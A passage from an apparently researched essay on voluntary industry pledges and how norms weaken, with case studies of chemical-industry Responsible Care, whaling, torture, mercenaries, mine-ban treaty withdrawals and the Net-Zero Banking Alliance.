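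Larger firms, better-known firms and firms that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to be members in 1990, as expected if they had the most to lose from a bad reputation. Members were also dirtier than other firms in the same line of business. Most of them had probably belonged to the association before it adopted the programme, so this is weak evidence of adverse selection. They may have joined for the lobbying and accepted Responsible Care in order to stay. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence, and they too were dirtier than those that stayed out, though by a smaller margin. King and Lenox found no sign that clean firms were leaving, so membership did not unravel as the theory allows.

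Members also did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, partly because that comparison relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about eleven percentage points, while members' rose by less than two.

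King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the firms outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss some of the programme's effect, because both groups would have changed. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, or may already have made the cheapest improvements. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

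Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of membership from existing differences between firms that join and firms that don't. A company joins for all its plants at once, so one plant may end up in the programme because of conditions at another. If Dow faces strict local rules in New Jersey, for example, it may have more reason to join, and its Louisiana plant then becomes a member too. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used conditions at a firm's other plants to estimate how membership affected a plant's pollution. The method fails if Dow copies cleaner equipment from New Jersey to Louisiana, because conditions in New Jersey would then affect pollution in Louisiana whether or not Dow joined. Their statistical checks found no sign of this, but such checks cannot rule it out.

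In an early draft, they studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In a simple comparison, toxic air pollution per employee was about 20% higher at members' plants. After the correction, the gap shrank to between 3% and 5%, too small to distinguish from zero, so most of the original gap reflected which firms joined. In the version published in 2013, they studied 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

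The change between the two versions is a reason to be cautious about claiming that Responsible Care made pollution worse. It is safer to conclude that the programme did not reduce pollution much. Even at the most favourable end of the draft's 95% confidence interval, membership reduced pollution per employee by only 2%.

### Accidents and share prices

The same researchers found a better record on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and concluded that participation made accidents less likely. A likely explanation is that much of the harm from an accident falls on the company itself, since an explosion can injure its workers and destroy its equipment, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on its neighbours. In terms of the earlier model, safety has a larger private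 benefit, so companies gain less from free riding. Advice from other members is also more useful to a manager who already wants to follow it.

Barnett and King asked whether Responsible Care had repaired the chemical industry's reputation. They studied 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 that killed or injured someone, excluding Bhopal, and measured how the share prices of other companies with chemical operations moved in the five days after each one. Before Bhopal, other companies in the same line of business lost about 0.3% of their share price after an average accident. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care they lost about 1.1%, and after the programme began the loss was negligible.

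The improvement came because accidents at members' plants now did less harm to the rest of the industry. Barnett and King think openness explains this. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, and a city manager who had visited an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears. If membership also reduced accidents, investors may have been right to worry less. But other things also changed around 1990, and accidents explain only 1% to 2% of the variation in share prices.

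Members got no more protection from other companies' accidents than non-members did. The restored reputation was a shared benefit, which invites free riding. Even so, *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, which uses ten years of data from the chemical industry, concludes that companies took part to maintain an institution that benefited everyone rather than to gain a reward reserved for members. This counts against the idea that most members joined to shield themselves from criticism. It fits an industry in which a few very large companies had enough at stake to keep the programme going while others contributed little.

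### Outside certification

The association changed Responsible Care in 2002, replacing the old codes with a standard management system and announcing that outside auditors would certify it. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that certification began in 2005 and that every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007. One reason for the change was that membership no longer set a company apart, because by 2002 legislation covered 75% of the activities that the programme required, up from 13% in 1988.

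The final version of *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compares the change in members' emissions after certification became compulsory with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. The researchers found no discernible average effect, and the result held under several statistical assumptions.

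The most likely explanation is that the auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. The programme set no level of emissions for companies to meet. Such audits can reduce policy–practice decoupling, because a company can no longer claim to have a system it lacks, but they do much less to reduce means–ends decoupling.

Certifying management systems may still sometimes work. In their 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues single out two studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, as the most systematic. Both found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Like Responsible Care, ISO 14001 certifies a management system, so something else must explain why the results differ. It may be that plants mostly choose to seek ISO certification, perhaps because they already intend to improve,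 whereas members of Responsible Care had to accept audits or leave their trade association.

### Expulsion and inspection

In 2003, Lenox and Nash compared four American trade association programmes, in chemicals, chemical distribution, forest products and textiles. They found that a credible threat of expulsion seemed enough to prevent adverse selection, while Responsible Care, which had expelled nobody, attracted the more polluting firms. This agrees with the theory, since Harrow has little to gain from joining a pledge if it will soon be expelled. But the four industries differ in many other ways, including how easily outsiders can see a breach, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of expulsion.

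A programme's grounds for expelling members also matter. The United Nations Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to support principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. A chief executive signs a letter, and the company then publishes a yearly report on its progress. The Compact has removed thousands of companies for failing to report, but it does not verify what the reports contain, so the easiest way to remain a member is to submit some report every year.

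In 2015 the political scientists Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash compared members of the Compact with non-members among nearly 3,000 American companies over its first decade. Members did worse on the costly, fundamental aspects of human rights and environmental performance, and improved only on more superficial ones. Berliner and Prakash conclude that members gained goodwill from belonging without making expensive changes. One would expect this pattern when nobody checks companies' reports, since writing a new policy costs less than building a new factory. But companies may also have joined because they expected trouble, in which case their records would have worsened anyway. Defenders of the Compact add that its founders designed it as a forum for learning, not as a way to police companies.

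Government inspectors can supply the scrutiny that a pledge lacks. In a 2010 study, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel looked at American factories, regulated under the Clean Air Act, that had reported their own violations to the government and committed to policing themselves. Factories were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

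Close inspection and explicit threats probably draw in different factories. A manager who volunteers when nobody is threatening the factory is more likely to have wanted the change than one who volunteers under threat, who may mainly want the threat to go away. The finding about factories with poor records is discouraging because they most need to improve and, if King and Lenox are right, are among the most likely to sign a pledge that nobody checks.

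The American nuclear industry had both a strong association and a strong regulator. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to assess one another's safety. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of the institute, judged it highly successful. The institute had fewer members than the chemical association, and they competed less with one another, so its success may not carry over to other industries. King and Lenox infer that penalties should come from informed outsiders, who have no stake in the industry's reputation but know enough to recognise a breach.

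Researchers rarely know whether companies kept a pledge. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law forced factories to publish their emissions, and they doubt that a similar study would be possible in many other industries. Researchers can partly reconstruct banks' lending after climate pledges, but scores of AI developers' compliance with safety promises depend heavily on what the developers choose to disclose.

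### When an empty promise binds

A company that signs without meaning to comply may still find the promise hard to escape. Once it has published a standard, its critics need only persuade people that it has broken the standard, not that the standard is right. Finnemore and Sikkink see the same advantage in written rules for states.

Employees can use even a slogan in this way. The Google workers who successfully opposed Project Maven cited the company's motto, "Don't be evil", in their letter to its chief executive. The motto would fail Jurkovich's test for a norm, because it contains a moral "ought" but names no specific behaviour. Google was also under pressure from resignations and bad publicity, among other things, so the motto may have made the letter easier to write without making the protest more effective.

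Courts usually need something more specific. In 1998 a Californian activist, Marc Kasky, sued Nike for false advertising over public statements defending how its suppliers' factories treated workers. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate and that the constitution protected what it said. In 2002 California's Supreme Court ruled that the statements were commercial speech, so the case could go ahead. The parties settled the following year, before any court had decided whether the statements were false, and Nike agreed to pay $1.5 million to a labour-monitoring group.

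The case showed that a company's claims about its conduct can create legal risk even when no law requires the conduct itself. But Nike responded by withholding its next corporate responsibility report. Unless the law requires companies both to publish a policy and to follow it, a lawsuit may lead them to publish less rather than follow their policies.

Responsible Care also gave its critics a promise to cite. The association had promised continuous improvement, so King and Lenox could test whether members were improving faster than other firms. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report as saying that this research directly helped the programme achieve its promise. When the Duke Chronicle reported the findings in 2002, an industry representative replied that new rules and outside verification had already replaced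 the old codes. Critics could not have embarrassed the association in this way if it had promised nothing. However, the later study of certification found that the rules changed more than emissions did.

The evidence that empty promises can constrain companies also has a selection problem. Most of it comes from cases where somebody invoked a promise and got a result, and nobody has counted the promises that critics cited without effect or never noticed. Companies whose employees hold them to their word may also be the ones that hired people who care about keeping promises. A fair test would compare companies that differ only in whether they had published a promise before a dispute began. Such companies are hard to find because a company that expects a dispute can decide beforehand whether to promise anything.

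## How norms weaken

Critics can use a company's promise against it only while other people care whether the company keeps it. It is hard to tell when people are ceasing to care, because a norm may lose its supporters before anyone breaks it, or survive years of breaches.

### Three measures of a norm's strength

Scholars usually judge a norm's strength by one or more of three measures: compliance, institutionalization and agreement. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (Lesch and Zimmermann, 2025) reviews all three. Institutionalization is how far governments or organisations have written the norm into laws, treaties and procedures. Agreement, which the literature calls concordance, is how widely actors accept that the norm binds them. Researchers who choose different measures have often reached competing conclusions.

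The ban on commercial whaling shows how a norm can weaken. The International Whaling Commission, where governments set the rules for hunting whales, adopted the ban as a moratorium in 1982. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) describes the ban's condition about thirty years later.

| Measure | The whaling ban around 2012 | Apparent strength |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Norway and Iceland took 516 minke whales in a year; Japan took about 420 whales under a scientific permit | Fairly high |
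| Institutionalization | Moratorium in force; only a three-quarters majority could change it | High |
| Agreement | In 2006 the commission passed a declaration against the ban | Low |

Each measure can be misleading. Catches stayed small partly because Norwegians and Japanese were eating less whale meat, so compliance required little sacrifice. The moratorium survived because neither side had the votes to change the rules, and a text protected in this way can remain in place after losing the support that produced it. Agreement is closest to what a norm is, but researchers have to infer it from government statements, which can be insincere when a government praises a rule it intends to break.

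Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider a norm stable as long as compliance is fairly high and people still recognize violations as violations. Other scholars measure only agreement and institutionalization. Leaving out compliance avoids the circularity that Finnemore and Sikkink warned about.

### Breaches that nobody punishes

Panke and Petersohn (2012), in *Why Some Norms Disappear?*, trace erosion to unpunished breaches. If one actor breaks a norm with impunity, others have less reason to keep it, and breaches can cascade. The norm disappears when people no longer regard the new practice as a breach. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann point out that Panke and Petersohn assert this last step but do not investigate it in their cases.

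The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter produced the first part of this process in a laboratory experiment published in 2000. In each round, each member of a four-person group received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so a contributor lost 0.6 tokens on each one while the group gained 0.6. The ten paint makers faced the same free-rider problem. When members could not punish one another, contributions fell over ten rounds. By the end, people whose partners changed every round were giving only about a tenth of their tokens.

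The same people also played ten rounds in which they could see what each member had given and pay to reduce that member's earnings. By the end of these rounds, people with changing partners gave around 60% of their tokens, and people in groups that stayed together gave around 90%. Many people paid to punish free riders they would not meet again, although they could not expect to earn the money back.

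Contributions can fall even when people still think that everyone ought to contribute, because they may refuse to be the only ones who do. Fehr and Schurtenberger (2019), in *The Dynamics of Norm Formation and Norm Decay*, therefore also measured what people thought members ought to do. Without punishment, early breaches led to more breaches, the standard steadily fell, and people agreed less about what it was. The chance to punish stopped the first two changes and increased agreement. If the same is true of firms, a pledge that members break for several years without being punished may be hard to restore by enforcing it later, because by then they will expect less of each other.

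Outside the laboratory, actors often test a norm with a small or ambiguous breach. Fazal and Gunitsky's *How Norms Die* describes how challenges "at the edges" can wear a norm down if its supporters respond weakly. Its example is Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. Russia took one region of Ukraine, whereas Iraq had tried to take all of Kuwait. Russia also appealed to other norms, such as self-determination. The response was mild compared with the annexation.

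In 2022 Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine and claimed four more regions. This fits Fazal and Gunitsky's warning about compliance, but governments still seem to agree with the norm against conquest. In 2014, 100 governments voted in the United Nations General Assembly to reject the annexation of Crimea, and 58 abstained. In October 2022, 143 voted to reject the new annexations, and 35 abstained. The larger breach made it harder for governments to say that the norm did not apply.

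### Disputes over application and validity

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that a dispute's effect on a norm depends on what the dispute is about. In an *application dispute* ("applicatory contestation"), the parties accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a case or what it requires there. In a *validity dispute* ("justificatory contestation"), some parties deny that the norm should bind anyone. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect application disputes about every norm, because nobody can foresee every situation, and especially about norms that are abstract or require people to act rather than refrain. Application disputes often strengthen a norm by clarifying it, whereas validity disputes tend to weaken it over time.

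Their example of the first kind is the responsibility to protect, which governments adopted at a United Nations summit in 2005. A state must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and if it fails, the international community must step in. Governments have argued about particular cases ever since. When a cyclone struck Myanmar and its military rulers refused foreign aid, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, invoked the principle. Other governments rejected his interpretation, and it became clear from the argument that the principle does not cover natural disasters unless a government is itself responsible for massive harm. The Security Council authorised force in Libya in 2011 but could not agree on a resolution about Syria. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider these disputes harmless to the norm because hardly anyone denied the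 responsibility itself.

That conclusion seems too optimistic. If governments affirm a duty but always find a reason why it does not apply, support for the duty stays high while the people it should protect gain nothing. The part of the principle that addresses the international community would also fail Jurkovich's test for a norm, since no particular state is to blame for inaction in Syria. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues later qualified the argument in *International Norm Disputes* (2023), finding that norms remain robust under application disputes if those disputes do not become permanent.

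The dispute over whaling changed from one kind to the other. At first, critics questioned whether Japan's scientific whaling was really scientific, and Japan worked hard to show that it was following the rules. The Makah, an indigenous people in the United States, also accepted the ban. They applied for the exemption for aboriginal hunting, even though industrial whaling had destroyed their local stocks and stopped their hunt for 70 years.

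Opposition to the whaling ban grew in the 1990s. Opponents said that governments had adopted it as a temporary measure while they were unsure how many whales were left, and that scientists had since found that some species, such as minke whales, were not endangered. Several Caribbean and African governments with little interest in whaling joined the opposition because they objected to Western countries deciding what others may eat.

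Deitelhoff and Zimmermann partly blame the whaling ban's supporters. American threats of trade sanctions helped stop commercial whaling in the 1980s, but continued threats and activists' attacks on whaling ships then turned a trade of little economic value into a matter of national principle. This complicates the lesson of the laboratory experiments, because punishment can maintain a norm among people who accept it but turn others against it if they consider the punishment unfair. (A fixed fine carries a different risk, since people may treat it as a price.) Zimmermann and colleagues likewise find that, in recent cases, whether disputes shifted to a norm's validity depended on how fair governments considered the procedures of international institutions. In their historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered more.

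The whaling commission also had no body that could settle arguments about its rules, and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think such a body might have kept the dispute from escalating. Later events offer limited support for this. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic permits were not for scientific research. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, but stopped hunting in the Antarctic. The ruling did not keep Japan in the commission, though it came after two decades of hostility. Japan's departure confirms that its government had come to reject the ban, but it did not lead many other members to leave.

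Open rejection of a norm may be a better sign for it than indifference. Duck of Minerva's *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms* suggests that authoritarian powers attack human-rights norms because they cannot ignore them. A dispute over a norm's validity probably does the most damage when nobody answers the challengers.

### Redefinition and exceptions

A government can also weaken a norm while claiming to obey it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American interrogators used methods, including waterboarding, that many observers considered torture. A 2002 Justice Department memorandum had advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain that accompanies death or serious injury, such as organ failure. This definition allowed officials to say they opposed torture and did not practise it.

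In a 2009 article, Ryder McKeown called the process by which norms weaken "norm regress" and argued that the norm against torture was in crisis in the United States. In his view, officials were breaking the rule and also campaigning to change it. Campaigners against land mines had persuaded governments to treat a military question as a humanitarian one, and McKeown thought American officials were doing the reverse by presenting torture as a question of security. He warned that further torture by liberal states might cause a crisis in the international norm too.

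In Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012), the political scientist Charli Carpenter doubts McKeown's evidence. McKeown relied heavily on the American public's apathy, but Carpenter thinks other governments' reactions are a better indicator of an international norm, and he had little information about those. She also suggests that breaking a norm might damage a government's moral authority more than it damages the norm, but accepts that openly claiming a right to do something differs from doing it and denying it. If McKeown is right, she adds, activists who press a government to clarify a secret policy may provoke it into defending the policy openly.

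In *From Norms to Normative Configurations*, Pratt (2019) argues that a researcher who calls a practice norm erosion takes a side in the dispute over whether it breaks the norm. Officials who defended the interrogations told him that they had not committed torture. Similarly, supporters of armed contractors say that contractors are not mercenaries, and supporters of drone strikes say that targeted killing is not assassination. Pratt prefers to study how particular practices and professional standards change, without assuming that there is a single norm to be broken.

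A simpler test may be to ask whether people who redefine what a norm prohibits would accept the same definition from their enemies. After the Second World War, American military courts convicted Japanese soldiers of abuses that included water torture. An official who defends waterboarding but would call it torture if another country did it to captured Americans is claiming an exemption, whatever the correct definition of torture is. The test also reveals a weakness in the distinction between application and validity. A dispute about a definition looks like a dispute about application, but a narrow enough definition can leave a norm prohibiting almost nothing that anyone wants to do.

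Kutz (2014), in *How Norms Die*, asks why the American norms against torture and assassination lost their hold even though they were clear and seemed well established. He thinks limits on the use of force are best protected by professionals who are somewhat insulated from politics and expect to act consistently for many years. In a democracy, frightened voters and politicians who invoke the public interest can override those professionals. He concludes that democracies are good at creating such norms but bad at keeping them, though he does not extend this claim to other kinds of norms. He adds that a norm can lie dormant and revive, as the one against torture arguably did in 2009, when President Obama moved to ban cruel treatment of detainees.

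### Precise norms in changed circumstances

Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, used six case studies to examine why some norms disappear while others only become narrower. They argue that when a norm's challengers are stronger than its defenders, the outcome depends on how precise the norm is and how stable the wider context is. A precise norm disappears if the context is changing, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit. If the norm is vague and the context is stable, the challengers only narrow the range of cases it covers.

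Suppose one group of paint makers has promised never to use a certain solvent, and another has promised to use as little of it as practical. If a war cuts off supplies of the substitute, members of the first group must stop making paint or break their promise. Members of the second group can keep their promise while using more solvent, by saying that nothing else is practical at the moment, so their promise temporarily stops restraining them.

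This finding appears to contradict the view, reported by Finnemore and Sikkink, that clear and specific norms spread best. Both could be right, because they concern different periods in a norm's history. Campaigners can shame offenders more easily when a rule is clear, but its supporters then have little room to adapt it when conditions change. Campaigners may therefore have to choose between a norm that spreads quickly and one that is flexible.

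The contrast may also be partly an artefact of measurement. Observers can tell when a precise norm is no longer followed because they know what it required, but a vague norm can lose all its influence without anyone knowing when. Counting such a norm as still in force makes vagueness look more protective than it is. A safer way to make a precise norm flexible might be to keep the rule exact and specify who may change it, when, and on what grounds.

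Norms can change quickly when the change starts with the strongest actors. Fazal and Gunitsky observe that colonial rule, which states had accepted for centuries, became intolerable soon after the Second World War, partly because both superpowers opposed it. They link such sudden changes to shocks that reorder the great powers. A market leader might have a similar influence on a pledge, especially if other firms decide whether to keep it mainly by watching what the leader does.

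### Do norms die at all?

In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue that scholars have declared too many norms dead. They say researchers tend to study one norm at a time, although each belongs to a larger structure of rules that helps it recover. Lantis and Wunderlich make a similar argument about norm clusters. Percy and Sandholtz also say researchers rely too much on compliance to judge whether a norm survives, since compliance rises and falls and a norm can survive even when many actors break it.

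Percy and Sandholtz describe three things that can happen to a norm other than dying. It becomes *obsolete* when it no longer matters to the people who live under it. The etiquette of duelling, for example, became obsolete when duels stopped. A norm is *modified* when people change its scope, perhaps by adding exceptions or extending it to new conduct, and *replaced* when another norm takes its place. Percy and Sandholtz examined the norms on mercenaries, submarine warfare, torture and declarations of war, all of which other scholars had called dead or dying, and concluded that none was disappearing.

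Part of this disagreement is about words. Percy and Sandholtz define a dead norm as one that has ceased to exist "in any form", a very demanding standard. Someone who asks whether a norm still restrains anyone may reach a different conclusion. Their advice to take a long view is sound for historians, but a norm's revival after thirty years doesn't help the people who went unprotected in the meantime.

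The norm against mercenaries gives each side some support. In the 1960s and 1970s, the United Nations condemned the mercenaries who fought in Congo and Angola, and governments began drafting conventions against them. When companies started selling combat services in the 1990s, critics objected at once. Petersohn's *The Anti-mercenary norm and the Market for Combat Force* recounts how people came to regard companies that sold offensive combat as mercenaries, but not those that provided armed protection, even in a war zone. The Montreux Document, a 2008 agreement with 54 members, reflects this distinction. Combat companies left the market while protection companies stayed in business, so up to this point modification is the better description.

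Combat companies later returned. Petersohn identified eleven contracts between 2013 and 2019, nine of which spanned more than one year. Nigeria hired about 100 contractors to help fight the Islamist group Boko Haram, Russia used the Wagner Group in Syria and Ukraine, and the United Arab Emirates hired about ten former special forces soldiers for work in Yemen that included assassinations. Nobody campaigned to change the norm, and there was no widespread outcry.

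Petersohn explains the silence with game theory. A few governments gain a lot from hiring fighters. The others would rather comply, but punishing those few would take substantial resources, and doing nothing would embarrass them if people noticed. Both groups therefore benefit from keeping up what he calls a "compliance façade". The façade suggests that the norm still had some force, since governments did not feel free to defend the practice openly. But breaches had become regular and people had largely stopped objecting to them, so the case is much closer to erosion than to modification. In 2023 the United States designated Wagner a transnational criminal organisation and Britain banned it as a terrorist organisation. These measures are weak evidence of whether governments objected to mercenaries as such, because Wagner had by then fought a large and very public war in Ukraine.

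Percy and Sandholtz have the stronger case on submarine warfare. A 1936 protocol barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship until its passengers and crew were safe, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all sank merchant ships without warning. Although compliance had collapsed, the Nuremberg tribunal still found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the protocol. It did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because of what the British and American navies had done.

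Lawyers and naval experts restated the rule in the San Remo Manual of 1994. They kept the protection for ordinary merchant ships and listed the circumstances in which a ship loses it, such as sailing in a convoy with enemy warships. This looks like modification, because the exceptions have checkable limits. But the manual does not bind governments, and no navy has fought a comparable submarine campaign against merchant shipping since 1945, so nobody knows whether navies would follow the revised norm in such a campaign.

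These cases suggest how to tell modification from erosion. After a modification, people can state the new rule, apply it to friends and enemies alike, and blame anyone who goes beyond it. In erosion, exceptions accumulate without a stated limit, or people stop giving reasons for breaking the norm. If paint makers who have agreed to avoid a solvent decide to allow it in ship paint because nothing else lasts in salt water, they have modified their norm. If one of them then uses it in bedroom paint and its rivals quietly do the same instead of protesting, that is evidence of erosion.

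### Withdrawals from the mine-ban treaty

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended that their countries leave the mine-ban treaty, which no country had left before. Two weeks later Finland's government announced that it intended to leave too. All five parliaments approved withdrawal by large majorities. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a country notifies the United Nations, so the three Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February.

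The ministers said that the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown considerably, and that their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend NATO's eastern flank. Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. The ministers also promised to keep respecting the laws of war, including the protection of civilians.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. In July 2025 it announced it was suspending the treaty instead. Several members objected that the treaty does not provide for suspension.

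Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the mine ban treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, told Reuters in April 2025 that he regretted Finland's decision to leave, and that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma on mines and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use them. The United Nations secretary-general, the Red Cross and anti-mine campaigners also protested, but the five countries that chose to leave were not punished by their allies.

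The five governments followed the treaty's own procedure for leaving, so unpunished breach does not explain these departures, and a study of members' compliance would hardly show the change. The governments disputed the norm's validity, but only in a limited way. They argued that countries in their position should no longer have to do without mines, without claiming that mines were an acceptable weapon for everyone.

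Changed circumstances are the explanation that fits this case best. The treaty bans antipersonnel mines completely and allows no reservations, so no plausible reinterpretation would have let Finland mine its eastern border. Governments facing a new threat and bound by a precise rule abandoned the rule, as Panke and Petersohn would expect. But the norm as a whole survived, and their theory is about whether norms survive, not which members leave. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, long after most of Europe, which suggests that they had always found the ban burdensome.

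The five countries may have been responding to the same threat or to each other. All of them border Russia or Belarus, which suggests a shared threat. But four announced together that they intended to leave, and a joint departure spreads the blame, so each may also have made leaving easier for the others. Norway borders Russia too and stayed, so a border with Russia was not enough by itself to make a country leave. The departure of a member with no threatening neighbour would be much better evidence of a cascade.

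In late 2026 the treaty still has about 160 members, roughly four-fifths of the world's states. Its institutions are largely intact, but agreement has weakened where states give up the most by complying, and the American reversal of December 2025 weakened it further. The norm is under more strain than at any time since 1997, but it is too early to call it dying.

### Questions for diagnosing a weakening norm

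These questions can be put to any norm that seems to be losing force, including one behind an AI developer's safety pledge.

- **What did the norm require, and of whom, before the trouble started?** The original wording matters, because people who want a narrower norm may claim that it was always narrow.
- **Are breaches becoming more common, or only easier to see?** A new inspection scheme can make a norm look weaker in the year that it starts to work.
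- **How do violators explain themselves?** A change from hiding a breach to defending it openly may be a worse sign than a rise in the number of breaches.
- **Who objects, and what does objecting cost them?** Criticism counts for more when the critic has something to lose by it.
- **Has anyone set a new limit, and does anyone enforce it?** If so, the norm may have changed without eroding.
- **Would those who want an exception grant it to a rival?** If they would not, they are seeking a privilege.
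- **What would bring back those who have left?** Someone who leaves because of a threat should be able to describe the conditions for returning. Someone who no longer believes in the norm will have no such conditions to offer.

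## The rise and end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance opened on 21 April 2021 and closed on 3 October 2025. In between, well over a hundred banks signed the same climate pledge. They voted to make it stricter, then to weaken it after some of the largest members had left. The alliance's rules and most of the dates are public, so it is a good case for testing explanations of why joint pledges fail.

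### What the banks promised

The finance arm of the United Nations Environment Programme, UNEP FI, convened the alliance. The alliance was part of a wider coalition of financial firms that Mark Carney, a former governor of the Bank of England, was assembling before the November 2021 climate conference in Glasgow. UNEP (2021) counted 43 founding banks from 23 countries, with combined assets of $28.5 trillion.

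A bank's own offices emit little, so the pledge was mainly about financed emissions, the greenhouse gases of the companies that a bank lends to or invests in. According to UNEP FI's *43 banks launch net zero banking alliance*, members promised to align these emissions with reaching net zero by 2050, set targets for 2030 and 2050 within 18 months of joining, and report every year. They also promised to set targets within three years for most of nine high-emission sectors, including coal, oil and gas, steel and farming.

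These promises specified who would act and by when, but they did not forbid any particular loan. The New Republic's *Never Believe a Bank’s Net-Zero Pledge* reported in 2022 that the alliance's texts never mentioned phasing out fossil fuel investments. The campaign group ShareAction had found that 25 European members provided at least $38 billion to 50 companies expanding oil and gas production. The alliance's spokesperson answered that targets consistent with 1.5°C of warming would restrict such financing "over time". Critics and members therefore disagreed from the start about what would count as a breach.

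The alliance grew from its original 43 members to 53 by July 2021 (UNEP FI, 2021), and its membership had more than doubled from the original 43 by the Glasgow conference. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) reports more than 138 member banks with over 40% of the world's banking assets. Membership peaked at nearly 150, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

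The convener's invitations and deadlines probably contributed more to this cascade-like growth than imitation did. Of the 34 euro-area members that Sastry and colleagues list, twelve signed in April 2021 and eight in October 2021, just before the Glasgow climate summit. Only eight more had signed by September 2023. Signatures bunched around two United Nations events and then tailed off, rather than speeding up as they would in a cascade.

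### What the pledge did to lending

Sastry and colleagues used the European Central Bank's loan records to study 331 banking groups, including the 34 alliance members. They had to separate the effect of joining from changes in companies' demand for loans. Suppose a member and a non-member both lend to a steelmaker and a hotel chain, and the member has set a target for steel. If joining matters, the member's lending to the steelmaker should fall relative to its lending to the hotel chain, and by more than the non-member's does.

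The researchers found no clear reduction in members' lending to the sectors they targeted. In their preferred comparison, it rose by about 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.7% fall to a 5% rise. Worldwide, they could rule out a cut of more than 4% in lending to mining, which in these data includes coal, oil and gas. They also found no clear shift towards renewable power, and companies that borrowed from members were no likelier to set climate targets. In an earlier version of the study, Sastry and colleagues reported that members had lent less to the sectors they targeted, but so had other banks.

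The evidence on emissions is less precise. It covers 844 companies and is compatible with anything from a 7% fall to a 6% rise among members' borrowers. The lending data also stop in 2023, when ten of the 34 banks had not yet set sector targets and the first targets were seven years away. The study shows that banks had not started to move their money by then, but they might still have met their targets.

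Joining may still have brought some benefits. Members' ratings for environmental and social conduct improved by about 0.6 of a notch after the alliance began, but this comparison doesn't include non-members, so the ratings might have risen regardless. Members made 1.39% of their loans to mining, compared with 0.47% for other banks. As with Responsible Care, firms more exposed to environmental criticism were more likely to join.

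*Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel* (Kacperczyk and Peydró, 2026) finds a different result for syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly, usually to large companies. Banks with climate commitments moved credit away from high-emission firms, which then borrowed less, invested less and shrank, but those firms' later emissions did not fall. The two studies cover different loans and commitments, so both could be right. If so, the ordinary loans show policy–practice decoupling, and the syndicated loans show means–ends decoupling, because the banks changed their lending without reducing the firms' emissions.

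The evidence from poorer countries is more favourable. *Walking the Talk* (2025) draws on a survey of 644 bank executives in 33 low- and middle-income countries and finds that signatories of international climate initiatives have stronger green practices than other banks. Their borrowers are also more likely to make green investments. Banks that already cared about the climate may have been more likely to sign, and executives may overstate their own banks' practices. Even so, the null results from Europe may not hold everywhere.

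### Tighter rules, then departures

American members had been uneasy for years, and in September 2022 some threatened to leave over strict fossil fuel targets from Race to Zero, the United Nations campaign that accredited the alliance's pledge. The alliance dropped the campaign's requirements, and the banks stayed. In October 2022, nineteen state attorneys general opened an investigation into six large American banks over their membership in the alliance.

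In March 2024 members nevertheless voted to tighten the rules. The new rules required targets to cover capital markets work, in which a bank helps a company sell shares or bonds instead of lending to it. UNEP FI (2024) noted that such work was some banks' largest source of attributable emissions. Members had until 1 November 2025 to comply.

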